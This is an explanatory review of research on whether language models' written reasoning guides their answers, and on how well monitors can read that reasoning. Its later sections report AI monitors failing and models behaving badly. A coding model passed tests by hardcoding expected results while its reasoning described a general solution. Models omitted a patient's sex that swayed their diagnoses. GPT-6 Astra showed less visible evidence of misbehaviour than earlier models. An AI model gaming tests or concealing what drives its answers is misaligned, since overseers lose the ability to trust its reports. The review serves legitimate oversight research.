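Zhou and colleagues also checked how often the same model loses a correct answer when it keeps reasoning without interference. They took 379 places in its reasoning where it had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. From 348 of them, it kept the answer all four times. Most of the losses came from a few problems, and continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average. So even after a small reasoning model has found the right answer, the rest of its text occasionally changes it.

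### Commitment in agents

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, from October 2026, describes how GPT-OSS-20B chooses its moves in a simple game. The model must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each turn it receives the whole grid as text, reasons, and outputs one of four moves.

The researchers made the model choose a move at up to 80 points in its reasoning for each of 1,276 decisions. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. The rise was nearly the same when they counted only text before the first mention of a possible move, so the model wasn't simply repeating a move it had already written down.

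The choice appeared in the text much later. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence where the model concluded in favour of its move. The forced move had stabilised before that sentence in all but about 0.1% of these decisions, with a median lead of 523 tokens. Someone reading the reasoning as it appeared would usually have been too late to stop a bad move before the model settled on it.

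Commitment was more gradual here than in mathematics and logic problems, where it had a sharp boundary. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Even when the model assigned a probability above 90% to the move it eventually chose, there was a 9% chance that its preference would still switch at least once. The commitment point can be identified only in hindsight, because a later change can't be ruled out at the time.

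The content of the reasoning also changed around this point. The share of sentences describing the grid fell from 68% before commitment to 29% afterwards, while the share working on the problem rose from 25% to 45%. This shift was larger than expected from ordinary progress through the text. Much of the visible problem-solving therefore came after the model had settled on a move, which is where post-hoc justification would appear. But some of it may have been planning for later moves or checking the chosen one.

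The choice still depended on the text. When the researchers took reasoning from one decision and placed it after the prompt for another, the forced move mostly matched the inserted reasoning. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. When that choice differed from the move the model eventually made, the forced move always switched if the eventual move had a probability below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time even if the probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in fewer than 10% of cases. However, the researchers forced the move immediately after the added sentence. A model that kept reasoning might often have returned to its original move, since Zhou and colleagues' planted errors also changed most forced answers but hardly any final ones.

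## Why commonsense questions draw more after-the-fact explanation

A model can justify an answer afterwards only if it could reach that answer without the reasoning. On most commonsense questions it can, since models usually answer them about as accurately without a chain of thought as with one. These questions are therefore natural candidates for post-hoc rationalisation.

### Where reasoning raises accuracy

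In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared accuracy with and without a chain of thought. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on tasks that a program could solve, such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

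They also tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Reasoning raised Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 40% to 95% on GSM8K, but only from 87.8% to 88.4% on CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, which mixes calculation with factual knowledge, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's response.

None of those models had special training in long reasoning, but the Sheffield study by Lewis-Lim and colleagues included two that did, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. The table gives the CoT gain in percentage points for these two and for the three instruction-tuned models.

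| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Llama-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +3 |
| StrategyQA | +8 | +9 | +2 | +7 | +8 |
| MuSR, team allocation | −3 | −2 | +9 | +17 | +14 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | −2 | 0 | −4 | +5 | +6 |
| MuSR, object placement | +1 | +3 | −6 | +7 | +4 |
| LSAT, analytical reasoning | −1 | +2 | +1 | +57 | +53 |
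| LSAT, logical reasoning | +1 | −2 | −3 | +6 | +6 |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | −3 | −5 | −4 | +3 | +5 |
| GPQA | +2 | +11 | +3 | +21 | +24 |

The largest gains are on LSAT analytical reasoning, puzzles about ordering or grouping things under a list of rules. Sprague and colleagues had found only small gains there. GPT-4o, for example, went from 30% to 38%, where guessing would give 20%. The RL-trained models went from 32% and 40% to around 90%. So the puzzles did need reasoning, and the earlier models weren't good enough at it. But on CommonsenseQA, better reasoning still adds almost nothing.

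High starting accuracy is only part of the reason. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B got 85% right on both CommonsenseQA and LSAT logical reasoning. Reasoning then raised its LSAT score by 6 points but lowered its CommonsenseQA score by 1. Reasoning may be unable to fix some of the remaining CommonsenseQA errors because the official answers are debatable. For instance, "department store" is a defensible answer to the revolving-door question.

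The distilled models are only an apparent exception. They gained 46 to 67 points on CommonsenseQA, at least as much as on any other set, but their first answers there were no better than chance, probably in large part because the forced answer failed. The gains are therefore weak evidence of how much the questions require reasoning.

### A gain of zero can hide changed answers

An average accuracy gain of zero from chain-of-thought doesn't prove that the reasoning was post-hoc, because corrections and new errors can cancel out. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 850 right before it reasons. Its reasoning then corrects 70 of the 150 wrong answers and makes 70 of the 850 right ones wrong. Accuracy is still 85%, but the reasoning has changed 140 answers.

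In general,

CoT gain = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled.

The share of answers that reasoning changes must be at least as large as the change in accuracy. It can't be larger than the sum of the error rates before and after reasoning, because a changed answer must have been wrong before reasoning, after it, or both. Qwen3-32B got 15% of CommonsenseQA questions wrong before reasoning and 16% after, so reasoning changed between 1% and 31% of its answers. On LSAT analytical reasoning, the range is 57% to 79%.

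In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-32B on seven sets of questions. It got 67.8% right when answering directly and 83.8% right with reasoning. They also calculated that an ideal policy, using reasoning only where the direct answer was wrong, would get 87.9% right. Reasoning therefore changed about 20% of the answers from wrong to right and about 4% from right to wrong. Some of these changes may be random, because the model picked its words partly by chance.

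### Confidence before reasoning

Cancellation is less likely if a model is already confident in its first answer. The Sheffield study measured this with normalised entropy. If the model gives option *j* a probability of *p*ⱼ before it reasons, and there are *n* options, then

entropy = −(sum of *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ) / log *n*.

A model scores 0 if it puts all its probability on one option and 1 if it spreads the probability evenly. With five options, a model that gives one option 96% and each of the others 1% would score 0.14. With two options, a model that splits its probability 80% to 20% would score 0.72.

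| Questions | Instruction-tuned | RL-trained | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| StrategyQA | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LSAT, all three sections | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| MuSR, all three sets | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPQA | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The RL-trained models usually began CommonsenseQA questions with a strong preference for one option. Qwen3-32B's confidence also stayed mostly flat as it reasoned. These results suggest that Qwen3-32B's reasoning mostly justified answers it already favored, rather than changing many answers in both directions.

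StrategyQA is a commonsense test that doesn't fit this pattern. Its questions also draw on everyday and general knowledge, but the RL-trained models were more uncertain when they started them than on any other set, and reasoning added 7 to 8 points. Sprague and colleagues had already found it to be an exception, with significant gains for 10 of their 14 models.

Starting confidence also doesn't reliably predict how much reasoning will help, because a confident model can still be wrong and its reasoning can correct the mistake. Instruction-tuned models were fairly confident on StrategyQA at the start, yet the two instruction-tuned Qwen models gained 8 and 9 points with reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 69% right without reasoning, compared with 71% for Qwen3-32B, so the instruction-tuned models' greater confidence probably didn't come from knowing more.

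### Recalling the answer in one pass

The simplest explanation for after-the-fact reasoning on CommonsenseQA is that a model can recall the answer in a single pass through its layers. For example, one question is about what Google Maps and similar services have replaced, and "atlas" is an option. A model that has learned to associate maps and roads with atlases doesn't need an intermediate step. In their work on confidence estimates, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the ideal policy would use reasoning about 75% less often on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, because the direct answer was usually right.

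Other kinds of recall show the same pattern. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 domains where reasoning brings little or no benefit, including factual retrieval and general knowledge. The probes in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* also predicted answers almost perfectly on social judgement, where reasoning hardly changed accuracy.

The commonsense questions in Garcia's experiment called for a word or phrase, and Qwen 2.5-7B got only 13% right from the question alone. This suggests that producing the expected answer is much harder for models than recognising it in a list of options.

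Some StrategyQA questions are also easy to answer in one pass, such as whether a Nike shoebox would be too small for a swan. Others require the model to combine facts that the question doesn't mention. Whether Aristotle used a laptop, for example, depends on when he lived and when laptops appeared. Writing those dates down could help, even though comparing them is trivial.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests this idea by running three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on StrategyQA, with and without the relevant facts in the prompt.

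| Model | No facts, no reasoning | No facts, reasoning | Facts, no reasoning | Facts and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 63% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama3-8B | 64% | 67% | 76% | 82% |
| OLMo2-7B | 57% | 61% | 71% | 74% |

Giving the models the facts raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points, about four times as much as letting them reason without the facts. Missing knowledge was evidently the larger obstacle, and chain-of-thought made up for only a small part of it. Two of the models also gained more from reasoning once they had the facts.

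The shuffled-text experiments in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* also suggest that reasoning helps partly by bringing relevant information into the text. In one set of 1,500 tests, accuracy was 50% without reasoning, 84% with it and 70% with the same words in random order, so the shuffled words provided more than half of the benefit. Wikipedia passages on the same topic provided almost none, so the words had to be relevant to the specific question. The tests used exam questions rather than commonsense ones, but the result suggests why reasoning adds little when a model can already recall what it needs.

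### No intermediate results to write down

A related explanation from Sprague and colleagues is that a chain of thought mainly helps a model carry out steps and keep track of the results. They divided problem-solving into planning and execution. In one of their problems, Courtney says a crowd numbered 48, and Kelly says that figure is 20% too high. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

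For mathematics problems, models wrote the plan as a short Python program. The model then answered directly from the program or worked through it step by step, or a Python interpreter ran it. For logic problems, the plan was a set of formal statements, and a logic solver replaced the interpreter. On many of the tests, having a plan accounted for less than half of the gain from reasoning. Models did much better when they could work through the steps in writing, and usually better still when the interpreter or solver carried out the steps.

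CommonsenseQA questions take hardly any steps to answer. Sprague and colleagues cite a question about where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Once the model arrives at "waterfall," there is nothing left to calculate. StrategyQA questions can have several steps, but each is easy to carry out, which fits the modest gains from chain-of-thought on that benchmark.

The LSAT results also support this explanation. The analytical and reading comprehension sections are from the same exam and both have five options per question. In the analytical section, a model has to remember which arrangements the rules have already excluded, and reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score by 57 points. Reading comprehension questions mostly depend on a passage that stays in the prompt, and reasoning raised the score by 3 points. However, the model had much less room to improve on reading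 comprehension, where it scored 86% without reasoning, compared with 32% on the analytical section.

These two explanations account for why reasoning contributes little to a model's answers on CommonsenseQA, but not for what the model writes when asked to reason anyway.

### Strong beliefs and one-sided reasoning

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compares after-the-fact explanation to human confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. The researchers defined a model's "belief" as the probabilities it gave to possible answers when answering directly, without reasoning first, and treated low entropy as a strong belief. They checked how belief strength related to the reasoning the model wrote, mostly for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA.

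When the model's belief was strong, its reasoning tended to be shorter. A larger share of the reasoning supported the chosen option, and a smaller share gave reasons to reject the others. The model also more often declared one option the best, and its reasoning was more likely to support its direct answer. A reader might expect these signs from post-hoc rationalisation.

Short reasoning that doesn't dwell on bad options could equally be a sign of an easy question. If the answer is obvious, even reasoning that helped produce it would look like this. Cases where the model was confidently wrong before reasoning are the most informative, because an easy question can't explain them. On these questions, Mistral-7B mostly stayed wrong after reasoning, and most of its errors came from reasoning that argued for the wrong option.

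The researchers also gave one model's reasoning to another model that had originally preferred a different answer. On CommonsenseQA, the second model switched to the answer that the reasoning supported in about 50% of cases when its belief in its original answer was strong, and in about 80% when it was weak. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the rates were about 40% for strong beliefs and 57% to 70% for weak ones. Even models with strong beliefs often switched, so a model may keep its first answer after reasoning partly because that reasoning rarely supports a different one.

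The theory explains differences between sets of questions less well. The researchers ranked the sets by how much they depend on subjective judgement and unstated knowledge, and predicted that reasoning would help less on those that depend on them more. Mistral-7B's gains roughly followed the ranking, from −2 points on CommonsenseQA to +13 on AQuA, the algebra test. But OLMo2-7B gained 14 points on CommonsenseQA, which the researchers ranked as the most vulnerable to bias, and only 4 on StrategyQA. They suggest that OLMo2-7B was less affected because its beliefs were weaker. This is plausible, but it means that the type of question alone doesn't determine how much reasoning helps.

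### Questions where most options are defensible

Commonsense questions also place few constraints on an argument. In algebra, a model has to make an error somewhere to justify a wrong option, and a reader can find that error. But when asked where people use revolving doors, a model can make a reasonable case for several options without stating anything false.

This could explain a contrast that Mirtaheri and Belkin found when they gave three models hints favouring each option in turn. Of the four question sets, AQuA was the one where models kept their original answer most often. Models switched to the hinted option considerably more often on CommonsenseQA. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a hint can change a model's answer more easily when a question is open-ended or loosely constrained.

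A model can start a commonsense question with a strong belief and still be swayed by a hint, because confidence in a first answer doesn't mean that it has an argument against the others. On AQuA, the three models in the confirmation-bias study scored only 22% to 29% without reasoning, close to the 20% expected from guessing. But when a model works through an algebra problem, it usually gets a number that matches one option, which gives it a specific reason to reject the hint. On CommonsenseQA, it may have only an association to support its answer, and an expert's opinion can outweigh that.

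Deferring to an expert may also be sensible when a question has no clear-cut answer. Following hints more often therefore shows that a model can argue for a different answer when it has a reason to, not that its reasoning on ordinary commonsense questions is post-hoc.

Models sometimes defend an option that their own text undermines. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) includes a response that first states that a student should measure the type of soil, which isn't one of the options, then calls every option unrelated to the question and picks one anyway. In another example, the reasoning describes an option as "elegantly connecting the hidden variables", although the prompt gives no logical link between meat prices and the other goods it mentions. Loose constraints may make such defences easier to write, but two selected examples can't show how common they are.

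### Is it the subject or the difficulty?

CommonsenseQA is easy for current models, so they may explain their answers after the fact more because the questions are easy than because they are about common sense. DeepSeek-R1 often had its answer early in its reasoning on MMLU and much less often on GPQA, but GPQA is both harder and more technical, so this result doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject either.

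Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, argue that difficulty is the main factor. They took correct chains of thought, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The error was a changed number or operation, or a false statement such as a confident claim that a wrong option is right. A model could ignore the error, correct it openly or carry it through to a wrong answer. They interpret a high rate of carried-through errors as evidence that the text constrains the answer.

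Their main model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, produced 21,238 continuations, and they ran smaller tests on two other models. Each pair in the table gives the model's accuracy with reasoning, then the share of continuations that carried the error through.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 87%, 4% | 75%, 22% | 58%, 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55%, 12% | 41%, 63% | 40%, 66% |
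| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39%, 5% | 52%, 3% | 20%, 17% |

Each model carried errors through more often on the benchmarks where it was less accurate. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fits this pattern too. Jia and Mu treat it as an exception because its rate was lower on MMLU than on GSM8K, but it was also more accurate on MMLU. They attribute its low overall rates to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek trained this model only to imitate R1's text, so any habit of checking for errors must have come from that text.

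The BIG-Bench Hard figure for Gemma is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that the model had carried the error through in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The 24% rate was still higher than the rates for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

MMLU offers the most relevant comparison for commonsense questions, since all 29 subjects had four options and the same kinds of planted error. Gemma carried 7.5% of the errors through to its answer in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Neither subject involves much calculation, so reliance on knowledge doesn't by itself stop the written reasoning from affecting the answer. When a model's recall of a fact is unreliable, a false statement in its reasoning can easily change its answer. Some of Gemma's original answers in global facts may also have been correct by chance, which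 would make them easy to overturn.

Jia and Mu's headline statistic is less relevant because it compares difficulty with the type of planted error, not with the subject of the question. In a statistical model of 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%. Their four levels of difficulty were GSM8K, MMLU, most of BIG-Bench Hard, and BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic problems, so any effect of subject would count as an effect of difficulty. None of the three benchmarks is a dedicated commonsense test.

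A bigger problem with Jia and Mu's interpretation of GSM8K is that Gemma clearly needed to write something to do well on it. When Sprague and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K, it got 25% right without a chain of thought and 89% with one. Jia and Mu conclude from Gemma ignoring 94.5% of the planted errors that it reached its answers through internal shortcuts and that the written reasoning played no part. But after a planted error, the model could still go back to the question and write out the correct calculation, so its recovery doesn't show that the text was unnecessary.

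The same model scored 81% on CommonsenseQA without reasoning and 82% with it. Gemma does well on both tests when it can reason, but only on CommonsenseQA when it can't. The difficulty that matters for post-hoc rationalisation is therefore how hard a problem is *without* written reasoning. This depends partly on the subject, because some kinds of problem involve more steps than a model can manage in one pass. Among questions that rely mostly on knowledge, difficulty varies with how well the model has learned the material.

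If that is right, reasoning should help with commonsense questions that are hard to answer immediately. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions that current models often get wrong, provides some support. Turning on extended reasoning raised accuracy on questions about social intent by 33 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 27 for GPT-5.4. For Claude, it also added 20 points on questions that a model can get wrong by relying on a default assumption, like the question about walking to the car wash. But it lowered accuracy in several other categories.

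*Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports a similar contrast in judging the tone of a text. On a standard accuracy measure, models with extra reasoning scored 4.8 points lower than their counterparts on film reviews and 3.6 points lower on product reviews. They did slightly better, by 2 points, at identifying specific emotions, but scores on that task were still below 40%.

Reasoning doesn't always help with harder questions about people, either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same series on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend. The reasoning models did better on one test, worse in most comparisons on another, and worse in every comparison on a third. Current models can fail to reason their way through a question even when it is too hard to answer at once.

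## Do stronger models depend less on written reasoning?

How hard a question is to answer without written reasoning depends on the model as well as the question. Before a model writes its first word, it can only do as much computation as its layers allow. A stronger model may have more layers, combine several steps of a calculation into one, or remember a fact that a weaker model would have to derive. It can therefore work out the answers to more questions before its written reasoning starts.

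Suppose an older model gets 40 of 100 questions right immediately and 85 right with reasoning, while a newer one gets 75 and 95. The gain from reasoning falls from 45 points to 20. Post-hoc rationalisation could account for at most 40 of the older model's correct answers, but as many as 75 of the newer model's. Most real results also suggest that stronger models depend less on written reasoning. In most comparisons, Lanham and colleagues' largest model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought more often than their 13-billion-parameter model did, and probes could read R1's answer earlier than those of its distilled versions.

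The figure of 75 is only an upper limit, because a model that can answer without reasoning may still use reasoning when it has some. The models in Dalton's experiment could add numbers almost perfectly without a chain of thought, yet they usually repeated a wrong total when Dalton gave them reasoning that led to it.

Stronger models can also attempt harder questions. On the LSAT's analytical puzzles, for example, reasoning helped the RL-trained models in the Sheffield study a great deal but barely helped the instruction-tuned ones. So a stronger model may need written reasoning less on a fixed set of questions but still need it for the hardest problems it can solve.

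A model can need its chain of thought to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes tests on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. One task was a difficult medical diagnosis that the models couldn't manage without a chain of thought. The patient's sex strongly influenced their answers, but their reasoning almost never mentioned that influence. Post-hoc rationalisation can't explain this omission, because the models had no answer to justify before they reasoned.

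### OpenAI's study of what changes as models improve

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how four parts of a model's development affect *monitorability*, the degree to which a monitor can identify particular aspects of what a model does, such as whether it will cause harm. The four were pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data that other models had written. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two proxies:

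- *No-CoT capability* is how well a model performs when it has to answer without a chain of thought.
- *CoT controllability* is how well a model can control what its chain of thought looks like, for example when a prompt tells it how to write its reasoning.

Researchers often express a model's ability without written reasoning as a time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which the model fails about half the time.

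No-CoT capability improved as the *perplexity* of the base model fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens *t*₁ to *t*_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × sum of log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)).

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

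Models that predict text better plausibly also reason better without writing out steps, because a base model can't write notes before it predicts the next token of somebody else's document. If a textbook prints "17 × 24 =" and then 408, the model can predict 408 only by remembering it or by calculating it in its layers. People often leave out steps, so a model that predicts their writing well has probably learned to fill in many of them internally.

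Some architecture changes also improved no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could both increase the other proxy, controllability. However, an earlier OpenAI study, published in March 2026, found that models controlled their chains of thought less well after more reinforcement learning. The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on what the training rewards.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. No-CoT capability measures what a model can do without written reasoning, not how much it relies on that reasoning when it does write it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so, and a model may lose the necessity but keep the propensity. The study is good evidence that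 the necessity is shrinking on tasks of a given difficulty, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning models still write has stopped guiding their answers.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collected further evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The blogger also urged every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models. Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in size, data and architecture, so a correlation across models can't show that perplexity itself causes the difference in ability. This may not matter much for predicting the next generation, since developers try to lower perplexity anyway.

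The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over its visible reasoning

The question became a public argument in September 2026, over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour on its standard tests than those of earlier models. The decline was uneven, with hardly any decline on some tests. Astra also tended to write less, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

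Astra controlled its chain of thought far better than its predecessors. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The card also includes an assessment by AISI, which found Astra much better than earlier GPT models at mathematics without a chain of thought. AISI warned that it had little time for testing and that this estimate might be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

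One result in the card supports the idea that difficult work still depends on written reasoning. When Astra had to solve mathematical problems that it couldn't do without a chain of thought, a monitor that could read everything it wrote always found the relevant reasoning. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't do complex reasoning of this kind unnoticed. This result is reassuring about the steps a model needs to write down, but less so about other influences on its answer. The models in the medical study also needed their reasoning, but they didn't mention the influence of the patient's sex.

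OpenAI and its critics mainly disagree about the cause of the decline. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" and gave three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise much of that. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining has made them "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper on monitorability and by then at OpenAI, said the company attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to architectural changes or direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

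The claims about architecture that caused the most alarm came from the press. On 2 September, Marcus (2026) drew attention in *Red Alert* to a story in The Information about a new OpenAI technique that would make models reveal less of their thinking. He argued that the technique might make monitoring difficult or impossible. According to draganover, The Information reported that Astra is a *looped transformer*, or recurrent-depth model, which sends its intermediate results through some of the same layers again before it produces a token.

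If the report is right, Astra can feed a result from its later layers back into earlier ones without writing it out as a token, so it can do more steps in a row without text. How many more depends on the number of loops. A model that repeats a few layers once or twice still has a fixed and fairly small limit on such steps, and will need text for anything much longer.

Some commentators doubt OpenAI's explanation because the decline was larger than they expected given how much Astra's general abilities improved. This is a reason to look for another cause, but it doesn't identify one, and a change in the training data could also be responsible. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text, so architecture could have contributed. A convincing test would compare two models with the same training and similar perplexity, one with loops and one without.

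Some people in this argument had worked together on the subject. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure and report monitorability. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for such a report to the AI Office.

None of the published evidence on Astra measures whether its written reasoning guides its answers. A short chain of thought with little incriminating content could have no effect on the answer, or it could contain only the steps the model needed. To tell these apart, researchers would have to cut or alter the reasoning, or track the answer with probes, as Boppana and colleagues did with R1. Outsiders can't easily compare Astra's accuracy with and without reasoning, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a mode that skips it.

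### A large model that writes little, or a small one that writes more

Guan, Wang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reached a more hopeful conclusion about earlier models in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They built three kinds of test. In the first, they changed something in the prompt and asked a monitor whether the change had influenced the model, much like a test with biased hints. In the second, they used problems with only a few routes to the answer, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems, and checked whether the monitor could find a valid route in the reasoning. In the third, they used tasks where some property of the result was certain. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the code still passes its tests, the model must have cheated.

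They scored monitorability as

score = true positive rate × true negative rate,

where the first rate is the share of real cases that the monitor detects and the second is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. More reinforcement learning did not materially affect monitorability at the largest scale tested. A monitor given only the chain of thought did considerably better than one given only the model's actions and final answers.

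Guan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. A large model that reasons briefly can perform about as well as a smaller one that reasons at length, and the smaller one was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model takes more computing power overall and sometimes sacrifices a little capability, which they call a "monitorability tax". This fits the mechanism behind the OpenAI lifecycle study, since the larger model probably does more of the same computation in its layers. Dependence on written reasoning is therefore partly a choice, because a developer can use a smaller model and let it write more.

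Guan and colleagues' finding about length can be true alongside the result of the hint tests by Chen, Benton and colleagues, in which reasoning that left out a hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it. Guan and colleagues compared settings that made a model reason for more or less time, whereas Chen and colleagues compared individual responses. A model can disclose more when it is given more time to reason, and still write its longest responses when it argues for an answer without mentioning the hint.

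Written reasoning can be informative without guiding the answer, because a monitor may predict what a model will do from an accurate explanation that the model wrote after it had decided. Guan and colleagues accept this, since they argue that most practical monitoring doesn't require faithful reasoning. Their results therefore show that longer reasoning gives a reader more information, but they don't establish how much of that reasoning the model used.

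### Training a model to make its reasoning matter

If stronger models need their reasoning less, developers could try to train them to use it more. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this after a model's ordinary training. They rewarded the model when its chain of thought gave information about its output that the prompt did not. The amount of such information is called conditional mutual information.

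For each prompt *q*, the model writes *n* chains of thought *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, each followed by an output *y*ᵢ. The researchers then measure how probable each output is after its own chain and after all the chains in the group. The reward for pair *i* is

*r*ᵢ = (1/length of *y*ᵢ) × [log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *q*, *c*ᵢ) − log(average over *k* of *p*(*y*ᵢ | *q*, *c*ₖ))].

Suppose a model writes four chains of thought for the revolving-door question, which has a one-token answer. The probability of "bank" is 90% after the one chain that supports it and 10% after each of the three that support other places. The average is 30%, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), about 1.1. If the probability of "bank" were 90% after every chain, including those that supported the mall, the reward would be 0, because swapping the reasoning would make no difference.

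This comes close to rewarding guidance directly, because the reward depends on what the model would answer after reading different reasoning. But the reward can also be 0 when all four chains supported the bank and the model needed every one of them. The objective encourages reasoning that distinguishes one output from another, which isn't quite the same as reasoning the model needs.

The researchers cap the rewards for roughly the most informative quarter of the chains, so the model gains most by improving the others. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. Otherwise it could raise its reward by giving ordinary words new meanings that a reader would not know. The training uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour. However, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier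 paper by several of the same researchers, showed that a monitor needs this kind of information in the text but can still fail when it is there.

Anwar and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affected the answer more after training by having the model continue from longer and longer parts of each chain. They called a passage *consequential* if adding it changed the probability of the chain's final answer by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% certainty. They used GPQA-Diamond and SCRUPLES, a set of two-option ethical judgements. Each pair of figures in the table gives the results before and after training.

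| Questions and model | Chains with a consequential passage | Share of passages that were consequential | Average sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUPLES, GPT-OSS-20B | 15%, 18% | 7%, 4% | 33, 61 |
| The same, with a biased hint | 24%, 32% | 9%, 6% | 35, 78 |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B | 42%, 45% | 29%, 28% | 71, 115 |
| The same, after training to write less | 37%, 42% | 26%, 31% | 24, 35 |

The share of chains with a consequential passage rose in every row, but by at most 8 points and with overlapping margins of error, so the evidence is thin. In the first three rows, the chains also became much longer, which gave them more chances to contain such a passage, and the share of passages that were consequential fell. The last row is the most encouraging because both measures rose. However, the researchers had first trained that model to write much shorter reasoning, so the new training mostly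 restored what the earlier training had removed.

Even before the extra training, 58% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains on GPQA-Diamond had no consequential passage. The reasoning in those chains may still have affected the answer, because many small changes could add up to a large effect and the 95% requirement will miss some real effects.

A programming experiment gave stronger results. It started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that often passed the visible tests by cheating, without revealing this in its reasoning. Its chain of thought might describe a general solution while its program just contained the expected test results. The new training raised the share of programs that really solved the task from 11% to 49%. A monitor's detection rate for the remaining cheating rose from 1% to 37%, with few false alarms. Rewarding longer reasoning instead, until the chains were about the same length,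 raised detection to only 4%.

Anwar and colleagues then swapped reasoning between the model before training and the model after it. Most of the improvement came from the new chains of thought, which the old model could already turn into correct programs. Changing which model wrote the program made little difference when the reasoning stayed the same. So in this case the reasoning guided the output, and training worked by changing that reasoning.

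The training didn't increase guidance in every case. On three sets of harmful requests, it made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning a better predictor of whether the response would be safe, but didn't increase the reasoning's measured influence on the response. The reasoning had become more consistent with what the model went on to do. For instance, it less often contained a plan to comply that the model didn't carry out.

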